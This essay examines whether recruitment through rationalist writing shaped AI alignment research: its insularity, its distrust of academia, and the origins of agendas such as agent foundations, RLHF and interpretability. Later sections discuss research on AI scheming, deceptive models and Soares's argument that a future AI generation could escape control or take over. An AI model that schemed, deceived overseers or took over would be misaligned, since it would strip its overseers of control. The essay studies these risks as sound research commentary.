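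For each agenda, the compilers recorded its research approach and how optimistic a view it implies, using another scheme by Ngo. Comparing the two across all 70 agendas would test the link between pessimism and method more systematically than Ngo's five groups do. But the compilers guessed how optimistic a view each agenda implies. Many people work on interpretability for the wages or because they enjoy it, and some of them may be very pessimistic. The compilers also tried sorting the literature automatically, as Kirchner and colleagues had, but found that the results were not very good.

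### Whether separate communities work together

If rationalist recruitment made alignment unusually inward-looking, alignment researchers should collaborate with and cite outsiders less than other research communities do. The best data are on links between AI safety and AI ethics, a field that studies harms such as discrimination by systems already in use.

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among people with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within either the safety or the ethics community. Roytburg and Miller counted shared authorship because citations are a noisier sign of engagement, though Jha and colleagues cite the figure as a result about citations.

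The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. Both are lower than the overall figure because a collaboration between the two communities counts against each group separately but only once in the total. The three percentages imply that, of every 1,000 collaborations, about 469 were within safety, 362 within ethics and 169 between them. If researchers had chosen co-authors without regard to community, about 51% of collaborations would have been within one community, so they did favour their own. But ethics researchers, few of whom presumably came from LessWrong, were nearly as separate as safety researchers. The separation may therefore reflect the tendency of specialists in any subject to work with people who share their interests.

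In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to read 3,555 papers, split almost evenly between AI safety and AI ethics, and examine how each field referred to the other. They found that 60% of safety papers never referred to ethics and 75% of ethics papers never referred to safety. Most references in either direction were superficial, and only 4.6% of papers engaged substantially with the other field or combined the two fields' concerns. Few papers rejected the other field's framing outright (1.48% in ethics and 0.34% in safety).

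Neither study directly tests the rationalist route. Roytburg and Miller left out arXiv preprints as well as forum posts, which excluded much of the writing in which theorists and applied researchers might have cited each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included preprints but grouped agent foundations with robustness and interpretability as safety research, so they would count a Forum theorist who ignored machine learning and an engineer who had never heard of the Forum as members of the same community.

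## Fieldwork and reporting on the field's relations with academia

Researchers and journalists who spoke to people in the field heard some open distrust of academia, which would be hard to see in publication records. Some researchers said they skip academic venues because these are slow or don't suit their work, and one professor said he avoided alignment to protect his funding. None of these accounts compares people who entered the field through rationalist writing with people who entered through machine learning, so they can't show whether recruitment caused the distrust.

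### Ahmed's study of the AI safety community

Shazeda Ahmed, an information science researcher, and her colleagues published *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* in the journal First Monday in 2024. A group's epistemic culture is the set of habits and institutions through which it produces knowledge and decides what to believe. Ahmed and her colleagues asked which practices keep the AI safety community going and analysed four of its activities, which Princeton CITP lists as online community-building through forums and careers advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

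They argue that recruitment and the production of knowledge reinforce each other. Their example is an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds forums where people debate the future of AI. The student decides to work on AI risk, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. Forecasts and prizes can strengthen this cycle. A forecast of imminent danger gives readers a reason to change careers now, and newcomers can see from a prize which questions the community wants answered. The notes to the Computer Says Maybe podcast episode *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* describe a community propped up by "its own spiral of reproduced urgency".

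The study can't separate selection from socialisation, because the loop would work the same way whether the forums attracted students who were already worried or persuaded students who weren't. It also can't isolate rationalist writing, because it treats effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk as one merged community. The imaginary student reads Bostrom, not the Sequences, and trained in computer science, so someone coding entry routes might well choose the machine-learning route. Ahmed and her colleagues set out to describe one community in detail, without a comparison group, but mainstream machine learning also has courses, competitions and job networks that teach recruits what to find important.

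The study appeared in a First Monday issue whose editors were also suspicious of academic computer science. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes their argument that the "power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" appears to limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. People can evidently come to distrust those publications without LessWrong's influence.

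Later critics have built on the study. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, for example, attributes much of today's research and policymaking to the culture that Ahmed and her colleagues describe. Ahmed has begun fieldwork on how AI engineers in the United States imagine utopias and dystopias, according to a talk announcement on Luma, *Fan Fiction, Science Fiction, and the Epistemic Community of AI Safety*. Judging by the talk's title, that work may deal more directly with writing like Yudkowsky's novel.

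### Interviews about academic expertise

Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott describe a more divided community in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (2025). Their material on AI safety includes 46 interviews from 2016 to 2021 with people in effective altruism, existential-risk studies and transhumanism, a movement to transform the human condition through technology. They added 15 interviews on AI safety for the paper.

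Some of their interviewees saw alignment as a risk to an academic career. A computer science professor said that if he were a better person he might spend more time on AI safety, but that he would stop getting funding and could support fewer students. A graduate student had rejected the arguments for AI safety because they seemed to conflict with what he knew from his machine-learning background. He decided to work on alignment after thinking about population ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with how much the welfare of possible future people matters.

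One effective altruist interviewed also questioned the community's expertise, pointing out that the main advocates for the movement's causes, including Yudkowsky, were self-taught. The interviewee thought critics were right to object to this, but believed that people in the movement had largely made up for it.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy, publicly changed his mind about whose judgment to trust on AI risk. In 2011 he declined to recommend a grant to MIRI, even though he agreed with many of its most controversial views. He knew little about AI research, so he looked to people who ought to know better, and few of them explicitly endorsed MIRI's mission. He also thought that if MIRI's staff had rare insight, they should be able to turn it into impressive achievements or affiliations. By 2016 he had decided that no field, academic or otherwise, could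 count as "the locus of relevant expertise" on risks from advanced AI, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about those risks than Bostrom or MIRI's staff.

His later view is compatible with trusting academia, since someone can think that academics have neglected a question and still trust them on the questions they do study. The view also led effective altruists to fund universities. Taillandier and colleagues report that the movement's organisations saw producing academic expertise as the main challenge in AI safety. Between 2016 and 2023, Open Philanthropy gave more than $270 million to safety-focused AI research. Its recipients included Russell's centre at Berkeley, while MIRI received $14 million, or about 5% of the total.

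### Why researchers skip academic venues

Transformer took the three reasons it quotes for avoiding conferences from Krueger's post *Publish or perish* (2023). The post is a "stylized recounting" of a few conversations with people outside both universities and the large AI companies, so it can't show how common each reason was. Krueger also saw the problem as an academic, since he ran a research group at Cambridge on aligning deep learning systems (*David Krueger on AI alignment in academia and coordination*).

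Krueger also speculated that researchers who don't publish have a "moat" around their work, because anyone who wants to join in has to come to them, and more experienced outsiders are less likely to prove them wrong. He called this speculation cynical but stressed that he wasn't accusing anyone of bad motives. One reader objected that anybody can read the Alignment Forum. Another thought that people exaggerated the burden of academic writing because they found it tedious, an explanation that, like Krueger's, doesn't involve distrust.

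The most detailed objection came from a researcher who had worked on alignment full-time for two years, drawing on neuroscience, without publishing a peer-reviewed paper on it. This person argued that, for some projects, getting into a machine-learning conference would halve real progress, or do worse damage by changing what people chose to work on. The researcher expected academics like Krueger to bring the good ideas into universities anyway. The same researcher still worked hard to reach neuroscientists, and believed that more of them knew the ideas as a result than if the time had gone into journal papers.

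Another reader replied that most people in the community were far less proactive, that many lacked a PhD, and that some had never written a peer-reviewed paper and so were in no position to weigh the drawbacks. This reader also suspected that reviewers would quickly show that some forum research was incomplete or duplicated existing work.

Some people expressed distrust of academia. A former neuroscientist called the Forum's way of publishing far superior to journals and wanted other fields to copy it, an opinion that could have come from working in academia. Another reader blamed "Eliezer's grudge against academia" for holding alignment back and for spreading a wider norm against academic publishing. If Yudkowsky's influence created such a norm, this would be socialisation by a respected figure as much as selection. But the reader quoted nothing by Yudkowsky, so the comment is only hearsay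 about his views.

Hanson, the economist who wrote alongside Yudkowsky on the early rationalist blog Overcoming Bias, held a different view and defended academic discipline. Another reader of *Publish or perish* found a passage in an essay on blogging where he warns that amateurs often start ahead of academics and then lose their lead. He says they rely on informal conversation, choose people through personal connections, and settle for agreement within a small group of enthusiasts.

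Academics had their own reasons for keeping away from the field. One reader had shown LessWrong articles to people in machine learning. Some dismissed the articles because they had never heard of the author, and others couldn't connect the argument to code or mathematics well enough to tell whether it was wrong. Transformer quotes Krueger's warning that unsupported claims on LessWrong, such as that AIs will be rational agents, lead some established academics to place its users at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know little but feel very confident.

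Researchers may therefore have avoided academia partly because academia had rejected them. If so, they would publish in academic venues more often as alignment becomes respectable, and there are some signs of this. Saphra told Transformer that safety is now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, and a reader who returned to Krueger's post reported "significant movement" towards academic publishing over two years. However, recruiting more academics to the field would produce the same trend even if no earlier member changed their mind.

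Slow peer review is a good reason to skip conferences, particularly for someone who expects human-level AI within a few years. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years elsewhere. The reviews can also be poor. ICML, a major machine-learning conference, has condemned reviewers who use ChatGPT to do their reviews.

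Machine-learning researchers have responded by posting papers on arXiv before review. Adam Gleave, the founder of the safety organisation FAR.AI, said that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter already. Self-publishing is therefore normal on both routes, and only the choice of a forum over arXiv needs explaining. Speed alone does not explain it, since a finished paper can go on arXiv without waiting for a conference, although it still has to look like a paper. Readers of *Publish or perish* disagreed about how willing arXiv's moderators were to accept reformatted forum posts, and the moderators had apparently accepted some and rejected others.

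Theory papers appear mostly on the Alignment Forum, perhaps because no one else wants to publish them. In *An alignment journal coming soon*, MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) describe plans for a peer-reviewed journal that would start with foundational research. They want work that deserves more scrutiny than a blog post gets but has little chance at a machine-learning conference, for instance because it doesn't improve a benchmark score. Existing venues also lack suitable reviewers for some of this work. The journal would pay its reviewers, publish a guide written by them with each accepted paper, and aim to take about a month from submission to publication.

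The plan to build a journal around peer review suggests that the people behind it don't distrust peer review in principle. The announcement also suggests how a community can put academics off without meaning to. One reader thought it sounded as if it were written for LessWrong, and picked out phrases such as "credibly status-accruing". The editors, who hope to be a bridge to other scientists, replied that this was "just how we tend to talk".

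### Trust, hiring and shared assumptions

Transformer's report from late 2025 argues that alignment researchers escaped some of academia's faults by building a small community with its own faults. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for much of the work the report describes, so this criticism comes from within the same funding network.

Under the Forum's membership rule, for example, a machine-learning professor who hopes to win members' trust by posting on LessWrong must first learn to write for a rationalist audience. The rule could therefore make people who entered the field by different routes write alike on the Forum, and could keep out people who dislike the style.

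Personal acquaintance also matters in hiring. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for his new team, Dovetail, told Transformer that it was "so much easier" to take someone he already knew than to vet "a random person from the internet". Employers in many fields have the same practical reason to hire people they know, but it can preserve the effects of early recruitment.

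Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of a field came by the rationalist route, but only 20% of current outside applicants did. Employers fill 60% of new jobs with acquaintances, who resemble the existing field, and the rest with outside applicants. The rationalist share of new hires is then 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%. If the field doubles in one round of hiring, the overall share falls from 70% to 60%. It would fall to 45% if every job went to an outside applicant. Hiring acquaintances therefore slows the change, and would stop it only if employers filled every job that way.

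People inside the field also worry about insularity. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 what mistakes the community had made, and told them to give their own views instead of deferring to others. Their answers included insularity, too much reliance on theoretical arguments, promotion of fringe views and a lack of independent thought. The sample may be unrepresentative, and some key organisations were missing.

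Insularity can affect experimental work too. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a trained model, has become very popular in AI safety. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leadership and associated grant-makers. Some researchers who study language processing complained that trainees in this community ignore mainstream venues and "reinvent" existing methods. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 about why academics had joined in anyway: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." If they are right, money and student demand can change what machine-learning researchers work on without any influence from the Sequences.

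Researchers made a related criticism in 2025, according to Transformer. They compared studies of scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals its overseers would reject, with research from about 50 years earlier on whether apes could learn language. They drew a warning from the ape studies about confirmation bias and insularity. People who fear rogue AI may see it in ambiguous behaviour, and most papers on scheming come from a small, overlapping set of authors who have argued that AGI may be near. The researchers take the danger seriously and want stronger evidence for it.

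This criticism concerns what researchers expect to find, however they entered the field. A machine-learning graduate who is convinced that AGI is close could over-interpret a model's behaviour as easily as someone who came to the field through LessWrong. One safeguard would be to have people who don't know the hypothesis judge the same transcripts.

Company secrecy also affects people from both routes. Around 2022, OpenAI and DeepMind began to restrict what their staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers for unflattering implications, and said this influenced which projects people took on. A safety researcher at such a company may publish little despite valuing peer review.

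### A pilot study of research norms

Distrust of academia would matter more if alignment researchers also worked without independent checks on their results. Navaie (2026) has begun to measure this in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. He coded ten alignment papers for five practices, as a pilot for a study of at least 30 papers. Four of the ten were about training models on human feedback, three about red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) and other safety evaluations, two about mechanistic interpretability and one about robustness.

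| Practice | Papers out of 10 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 4 | 16.8–68.7% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 | 1.8–40.4% |
| Independent verification | 0 | 0–27.8% |
| Discussion of remaining risk or uncertainty | 9 | 59.6–98.2% |
| Complete reporting | 1 | 1.8–40.4% |

None of the ten papers cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim. Navaie used the Wilson method for his confidence intervals. When a practice appears in none of n papers, the upper limit is z² / (n + z²), where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For ten papers, that is 3.84 / 13.84, or 27.8%. Navaie concludes that independent verification can't be common in alignment research. But even if one paper in five had it, a random sample of ten would contain none about 11% of the time.

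The measure may also miss later checks, because other researchers usually replicate a result after its publication and the original paper can't cite their work. Navaie did all the coding himself, so it isn't yet known whether someone else would have reached the same scores. The full study will use two coders.

Navaie's pilot provides no evidence about how researchers entered the field, because he didn't record the authors' backgrounds. All ten papers came from experimental research areas, so none was about agent foundations. He also didn't code a comparison sample of ordinary machine-learning papers, and he says independent replication is uncommon in machine learning too. To compare the two routes, he would need to ask authors how they entered the field and compare papers on similar subjects published at about the same time.

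## How the main agendas began, and what their founders say

The history of four major agendas only loosely fits the idea that how people entered the field decided what they worked on. If it had, readers of rationalist writing would have founded the theoretical agendas, and machine-learning researchers the experimental ones. Agent foundations grew out of the rationalist community. But Paul Christiano, the leading advocate of prosaic alignment, had also been active on LessWrong for years and had written agent-foundations papers before he changed direction.

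Much of this history comes from *What just happened?* (2026) by Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher who knew many of the people involved. He is also a party to the dispute, since he now works on agent foundations and thinks the field's turn towards practical work did great harm. His account is therefore better evidence of what people worked on, and when, than of why they did it.

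### Agent foundations

Yudkowsky wrote most of the rationalist writing that later recruits read, so he can't have entered alignment through it. He came from transhumanism, as did many of LessWrong's first users, and he was enthusiastic about AI before he became a pessimist. One reader of Ngo's history recalls that by 2010 Yudkowsky no longer wanted to speed up AI, though his institute as a whole still did.

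An early paper in this line of work is *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), whose first author was Christiano. In the 1930s the logician Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent formal language rich enough to describe its own sentences can't define which of them are true, because it could then form a sentence that asserts its own falsehood. An AI that reasons about its own reasoning would run into the same problem.

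Christiano and his co-authors replaced truth with probability. Let P(φ) be the probability that a system gives to a sentence φ, and let the system's language include a symbol for P, so that it can also assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. They proved that a coherent P can satisfy this rule for all fractions a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

In words, when the system's probability for a sentence lies between a and b, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. Let G be the sentence "P(G) is less than one half". If P(G) were less than one half, the system would assign probability 1 to that statement, which is G itself, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were more than one half, the system would assign probability 1 to G being false, so P(G) would be 0. P(G) must therefore be exactly one half. This causes no contradiction, because the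 system can assign probability 1 to P(G) lying in any interval around one half, however narrow, without assigning probability 1 to its exact value.

A logic professor told Ngo that this result should be in every logic textbook. The result is a very pure example of theory-first research, since proving it required no data or neural network.

### Prosaic alignment and scalable oversight

Over the next few years Christiano developed a different approach, prosaic alignment. *What just happened?* describes the essay that set it out as an argument against two groups. One thought nobody could do useful work without knowing more about what powerful AI would look like. The other, especially people at MIRI, thought aligning an AI built with existing methods was probably infeasible, and that researchers first had to understand intelligence much better.

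In 2018 Christiano also argued that AI would transform the world gradually, whereas Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump. If weak systems turn into dangerous ones over several years, researchers can practise on each generation before the next arrives, but after a sudden jump the dangerous system may be too different from earlier ones for that practice to help.

Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike proposed other methods of scalable oversight at about the same time. Irving worked on debate, and Leike on recursive reward modelling, in which people train AI systems on easier tasks and then use them to help judge harder ones. In practice, Christiano, Irving and Leike all worked on a simpler method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a system's outputs and developers train the system to produce outputs that would get high ratings.

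The first RLHF experiments taught simple behaviour to agents in toy environments. Later papers applied the method to language models, leading to OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI's raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those from a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

Ngo sees this as the point where engineering replaced the original idea. He argues that Christiano's case for amplification relied on the safety of imitating people, yet the papers added RLHF because it improved performance. The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team replied that researchers should study the simple method first. If debate seemed to work and nobody had tested RLHF alone, the human ratings might account for the entire result. This is a good reason to start with RLHF, but not a reason to study only RLHF. Ngo knows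 of only two attempts at more principled research on scalable oversight at OpenAI, and neither went far.

### The empirical programme of "Concrete Problems"

Dario Amodei was still new to alignment in 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared with him as lead author. But he had already heard the rationalist case. *What just happened?* refers to a discussion he had with Yudkowsky in 2014.

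His co-authors included John Schulman, who worked mainly on reinforcement learning, and Jacob Steinhardt, who says he entered machine learning in 2011 and came to value philosophical arguments about AI only later. Christiano, one of LessWrong's most active alignment researchers, also co-wrote the paper, which is the best known from the machine-learning route. One of its five problems, scalable oversight, became his main subject.

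Amodei later explained his reasoning to the journalist Karen Hao for her book *Empire of AI*. Nobody knew what AGI would look like, he said, so OpenAI looked for systems that weren't AGI but presented some of the same opportunities and difficulties. MIRI didn't know what the first AGI would look like either, but it responded by studying what would have to be true of any intelligent agent.

Amodei's reasoning also gave him a motive to build larger models. In 2019 he told Hao that OpenAI wanted a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. He led the push to scale up from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and then GPT-3, partly on the grounds that it would help alignment research. Christiano agreed with him about studying existing methods but apparently not about how quickly to advance them, since he told Ngo that he hadn't supported scaling up GPT-2.

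### Mechanistic interpretability

Chris Olah, another co-author of *Concrete Problems*, pioneered mechanistic interpretability and later led Anthropic's team. In his early work he looked for circuits, small groups of connected parts in a neural network that carry out a recognisable task. The team later described a mathematical framework for circuits in language models and a component called an induction head. If a text mentions "Mrs Dalloway" and, a page later, the word "Mrs" again, an induction head locates the earlier "Mrs" and makes the word that followed it, "Dalloway", more likely to come next.

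Ngo recalls that before this work, most machine-learning researchers treated networks as black boxes. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* calls the work probably the most broadly respected direction in alignment. It was also the most popular research direction in *Big Picture AI Safety*, where six of the 17 interviewees favoured it and two opposed it.

Evan Hubinger gave the interviewer the strongest argument for studying the internals of models. A developer who worries that a model is deceptive can change how it is trained, but has little idea whether a given change makes deception more or less likely. He argued that developers could find out reliably only by looking inside the model.

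Interpretability doesn't fit neatly into either theoretical or experimental alignment work. Its researchers study existing networks, but to understand them rather than improve them. Ngo is very critical of most experimental alignment work, but he thinks parts of interpretability could lead to a scientific revolution. The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team warned him that many interpretability researchers consider their own field unhealthy and much of its progress illusory.

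### Route against agenda

| Agenda | Founder or early author | Route, as others describe it | Route, in the founder's own account | Early work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Yudkowsky | Transhumanism, before the rationalist community formed | — | MIRI's technical agenda (2014) |
| Agent foundations | Soares | — | — | MIRI's technical agenda (2014) |
| Prosaic alignment | Christiano | LessWrong from 2010; doctorate in learning theory, 2017 | — | Essays on prosaic AI and amplification; RLHF |
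| Prosaic alignment | Irving, Leike | — | — | Debate; recursive reward modelling; RLHF |
| "Concrete Problems" | Amodei | New to alignment in 2016; in discussion with Yudkowsky by 2014 | — | *Concrete Problems* (2016) |
| "Concrete Problems" | Steinhardt | — | Machine learning, from 2011 | *Concrete Problems* (2016) |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Olah | — | — | Circuits |

A dash marks an open cell. It doesn't mean that the founder never described how they entered the field.

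Steinhardt's row fits the selection claim, but Christiano's doesn't. Yudkowsky founded the route that others took, and Amodei had talked to him before writing the paper that made alignment respectable in machine learning. Even a perfect match between route and agenda would be weak evidence, because the agendas share authors and all four succeeded well enough for people to remember who started them. A rationalist who proposed an experimental agenda in 2012 and attracted no followers would not be in the table.

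### Christiano as the hard case

Christiano was on LessWrong from 2010 and worked on theory, then became the best-known advocate of prosaic approaches. His career refutes the strict version of the claim, that people who came through LessWrong were bound to prefer theory and distrust such approaches.

We can learn much less about tendencies from Christiano's case. If, to use invented numbers, every founder who came through LessWrong had an 80% chance of choosing theory, the chance that at least one of three such founders would choose something else is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. So a single prominent exception is quite likely even when the tendency is strong. Christiano was also training in learning theory while his views changed, so we can't tell from his case whether that training, the early success of deep learning or further thought changed them.

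According to *What just happened?*, his public writings were the main arguments that changed the alignment community's mind about existing methods. He knew what LessWrong's readers believed, and he answers MIRI's objection directly in his essay on prosaic alignment. An outsider making the same case might have had a harder time getting a hearing. If so, rationalist recruitment helped produce both MIRI's agenda and its main rival.

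Christiano later returned to theory. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* describes his later research on "heuristic arguments" as an attempt to solve alignment with elaborate mathematical proofs, and objects that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments and intuition. His work in 2013, at OpenAI and after he left could put him in three different categories. He may have kept a liking for conceptual problems throughout, first about ideal reasoners and then about the systems people were actually building. If so, his case fits recruitment that selected for method better than recruitment that selected for distrust of prosaic AI.

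Ngo himself was fairly dismissive of agent foundations for his first five years in AI safety, when he worked as a research engineer, a doctoral student in philosophy, a forecaster and a governance researcher. He took it up about two years ago, despite lacking a strong background in mathematics. He credits the choice to what he had seen go wrong elsewhere in the field, rather than to an early taste for proofs.

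Ngo also thinks the name "prosaic AI alignment" confused people. Christiano apparently meant the alignment of prosaic AI, but readers could take it to mean prosaic methods of aligning AI. This made it easy to overlook a third option: letting companies build AI with ordinary neural networks, then aligning it using a deeper understanding of intelligence. A researcher who favours this option is neither for nor against prosaic alignment in the usual sense.

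### MIRI's case for theory first

Whether MIRI's arguments are good doesn't depend on what sort of person finds them convincing. In 2015 Soares described choosing problems by asking what researchers still couldn't solve if the challenge were far simpler. Building an AI that makes diamonds is one such problem, because even with unlimited computing power, an engineer wouldn't know how to make it find diamonds in its model of the world. MIRI called work on such problems "deconfusion", and its staff thought real systems were a bad place to start because of their extra complications.

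Yudkowsky made a related argument in a 2018 dialogue about people who want to send a rocket to the moon but have never discovered Newtonian mechanics. Most of them assume they need better engineering. One researcher wants to know how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the earth forever. Nobody plans to travel by cannonball, but someone who can't solve that problem doesn't understand the forces that will act on a rocket. The researcher, who speaks for Yudkowsky, repeatedly warns her listener not to look for a direct link between her results and a rocket design.

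The analogy explains why MIRI's papers looked so remote from machine learning. It also makes the work hard to judge from outside, because a project that will produce a new mechanics may look for many years just like one that will produce nothing. The argument also has a gap. Even if people are confused about ideal agents with unlimited computing power, resolving that confusion might do little to help them understand a neural network whose goals nobody wrote down.

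MIRI also had specific objections to prosaic methods. Christiano hoped that if a system imitating a person is safe, many copies of it working together could be safe and more capable. Yudkowsky replied that this obscures the hard part of the problem, which is how the copies interact. For example, an organisation of reliable clerks can still do something none of them intended.

Soares later described a "hard bit" of alignment that he says most current proposals neglect. He expects AI systems to reach a point where their abilities suddenly apply to almost everything. Different kinds of training tend to produce the same general skills because those skills are useful for many tasks, but he thinks nothing similar pulls a system towards what people want. Its good behaviour, which developers had tested only on narrower tasks, may then break down just as it becomes powerful.

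The plan of using each generation of AI to help make the next one safe has two requirements, according to the head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team. Generation N must not take over, and it must help researchers enough that both requirements hold for generation N + 1. Soares's argument implies that the plan will fail at some generation even if it has worked for every earlier one. Ngo adds that developers have no reliable measure of how close a system is to taking over, so the plan would appear to be working until it failed.

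Current systems offer some evidence against the older fears. Alex Turner said in an interview for *Big Picture AI Safety* that language models aren't "literal genies" that misread every request. Someone can ask for a short script in a few words and usually get what they had in mind. But Soares's prediction concerns more capable systems, so well-behaved chatbots don't refute it. Limiting the prediction to those systems shields it from evidence that should count against it at least a little. If several more generations gained broad abilities and stayed under control, the prediction would look much weaker, though testing it this way would be risky.

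### What MIRI's critics said in interviews

Nine of the 17 people in *Big Picture AI Safety* worried that the field relied too much on theoretical arguments like those in the Sequences and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Turner complained of long chains of abstract reasoning and loose analogies that nobody had looked for ways to test. Jamie Bernardi pointed out that the leading AI systems get their abilities from huge amounts of human data and don't resemble the ideal reasoners of the early literature. He said that if such a system seeks power, it may have learned this from people.

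Four interviewees extended the complaint to research, and two cited MIRI's use of idealised models such as AIXI. AIXI is an imaginary agent that predicts the world much as Solomonoff's predictor does and always picks the actions with the highest expected reward. That criticism is only partly fair, because Soares and Fallenstein discussed Solomonoff's predictor largely to show what such models leave out.

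The interviewer invited some MIRI staff, but none was available. He considered their absence especially problematic because so many others criticised MIRI. His sample can show that this criticism was common among experts elsewhere, but not how well MIRI could answer it. He also counted only the people who raised a point, so the other eight didn't necessarily think the field's reliance on theory was healthy.

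Hubinger did defend MIRI. He said that when it did most of its theoretical work, there were no capable general-purpose models to experiment on, so theory was the best anyone could do. Now that such models exist, he thinks the best work is all empirical. This is a serious alternative to the selection claim, because the early field may have favored theory simply because it had nothing to test. If so, we would expect theorists to turn to experiments once good models became available. Hubinger's view shifted that way, but Christiano's later work and Ngo's change of direction don't fit, so the lack of models can't be the whole explanation.

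Holly Elmore's explanation is closer to selection. She suspected that many people in AI safety wanted the solution to be technical because they could then save the world by doing work they already enjoyed. Her explanation applies to experimenters as well as theorists.

The critics also disagreed with Ngo about MIRI's secrecy. MIRI began keeping its research private by default because it feared the results might speed up AI. Ngo saw this as a sign of integrity, since it meant giving up recognition. Ajeya Cotra thought it suggested the results weren't very good, because secret work gets little outside feedback and people with impressive results are tempted to share them.

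### Ngo and Dai on what went wrong

Ngo believes the early rationalist community's great strength was its ability to take simple ideas seriously and build on them. One such idea is that a trained AI may acquire goals different from the objective used to train it. This now seems obvious, but he thinks few other communities could have discussed it productively at the time. In his view, science advances through new concepts like this, and most alignment researchers have stopped looking for them.

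The field had meant to advance alignment faster than it advanced AI's capabilities. *What just happened?* argues that it did the reverse, and that this happened at all three leading companies:

- At OpenAI, alignment researchers worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, partly because a model that looks things up might be more honest. It became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT.
- At DeepMind, Irving persuaded colleagues to take large language models seriously after he arrived from OpenAI. He then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF.
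- Anthropic's first paper described building a general assistant so that researchers would have something to align.

Some researchers justified their work by the danger of an "overhang". They argued that if companies leave easy improvements unused, someone may later make them all at once and cause a sudden jump, so it is safer to make them now. Ngo objects that people applied this reasoning to whichever kind of progress they already wanted to speed up. The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, who disagrees with Ngo about much else, also thinks the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked in retrospect.

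Ngo's diagnosis implies that work done in the name of safety will keep making AI more capable. If his facts are right, that has already happened several times. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes a list in which he extends the prediction to the present, warning against building automated alignment researchers and against trusting Anthropic as people once trusted OpenAI.

But one reader of his history offered a simpler explanation, that advancing capabilities was much easier than advancing alignment, and that telling people AGI mattered was bound to make some of them race to build it. This would explain the same events even if no one had reasoned badly. Choosing between the explanations requires knowing whether the field had a better option, and Ngo says he can't reliably judge what would have happened otherwise.

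The size of the effect is also uncertain. Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same impact if OpenAI had simply trained it on examples of good dialogue. The InstructGPT result suggests that RLHF mattered more than that. But Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher, points out that OpenAI had trained the model to please the same raters who then judged it.

The timing is also a difficulty for Ngo. Yudkowsky's institute co-hosted the event where he introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel, years before Christiano wrote about prosaic AI. Sebastian Mallaby writes in *The Infinity Machine* that Yudkowsky's endorsement meant a lot to Thiel. The theory-first community therefore helped one of the leading companies get started before the practical turn began. Ngo acknowledges this, and counts the field's later courting of Silicon Valley as one of its mistakes.

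Wei Dai, an early LessWrong contributor and cryptocurrency pioneer, thinks Ngo is too generous to the early community. He argues that people in general are very bad at strategy and philosophy, and that MIRI was no exception. For years, MIRI planned to have a small team, with perhaps a single philosopher, build a friendly AI that would improve itself. Dai criticised the plan when most of LessWrong supported it. He says that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, the money would have funded this plan.

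Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Dai cited its stated plan from around 2013 and the lack of any clear retraction. He also cited a report from someone who had worked at MIRI between 2015 and 2017 that MIRI was recruiting for a serious attempt at AGI. He added that by 2016 MIRI was moving towards a more limited AI that would perform one decisive task. Elmore gave him some support in her interview, where she said the institute never gave up on building AGI when it turned to safety.

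Ngo's best reply is that the plan would have failed safely. Its first step was to solve agent foundations, and a team stuck there would have built nothing dangerous. This is roughly what happened, so MIRI's handling of a powerful AI has never been tested. Dai's general claim is also hard to test, because nearly any mistake fits a theory that people are bad at strategy.

The two diagnoses have different implications for recruitment, though. If Ngo is right, the field did best when most of its members had come through rationalist writing, and lost something as others joined. If Dai is right, the first recruits were good at seeing the problem but no better than anyone else at deciding what to do about it, and hiring more people like them would not have fixed that.

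Funding complicates both accounts. By Ngo's count, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and MIRI $3.75 million. With that gap in funding, prosaic work would probably have grown faster than agent foundations even if every new recruit had read the Sequences.

### Whether newcomers choose the easy problems

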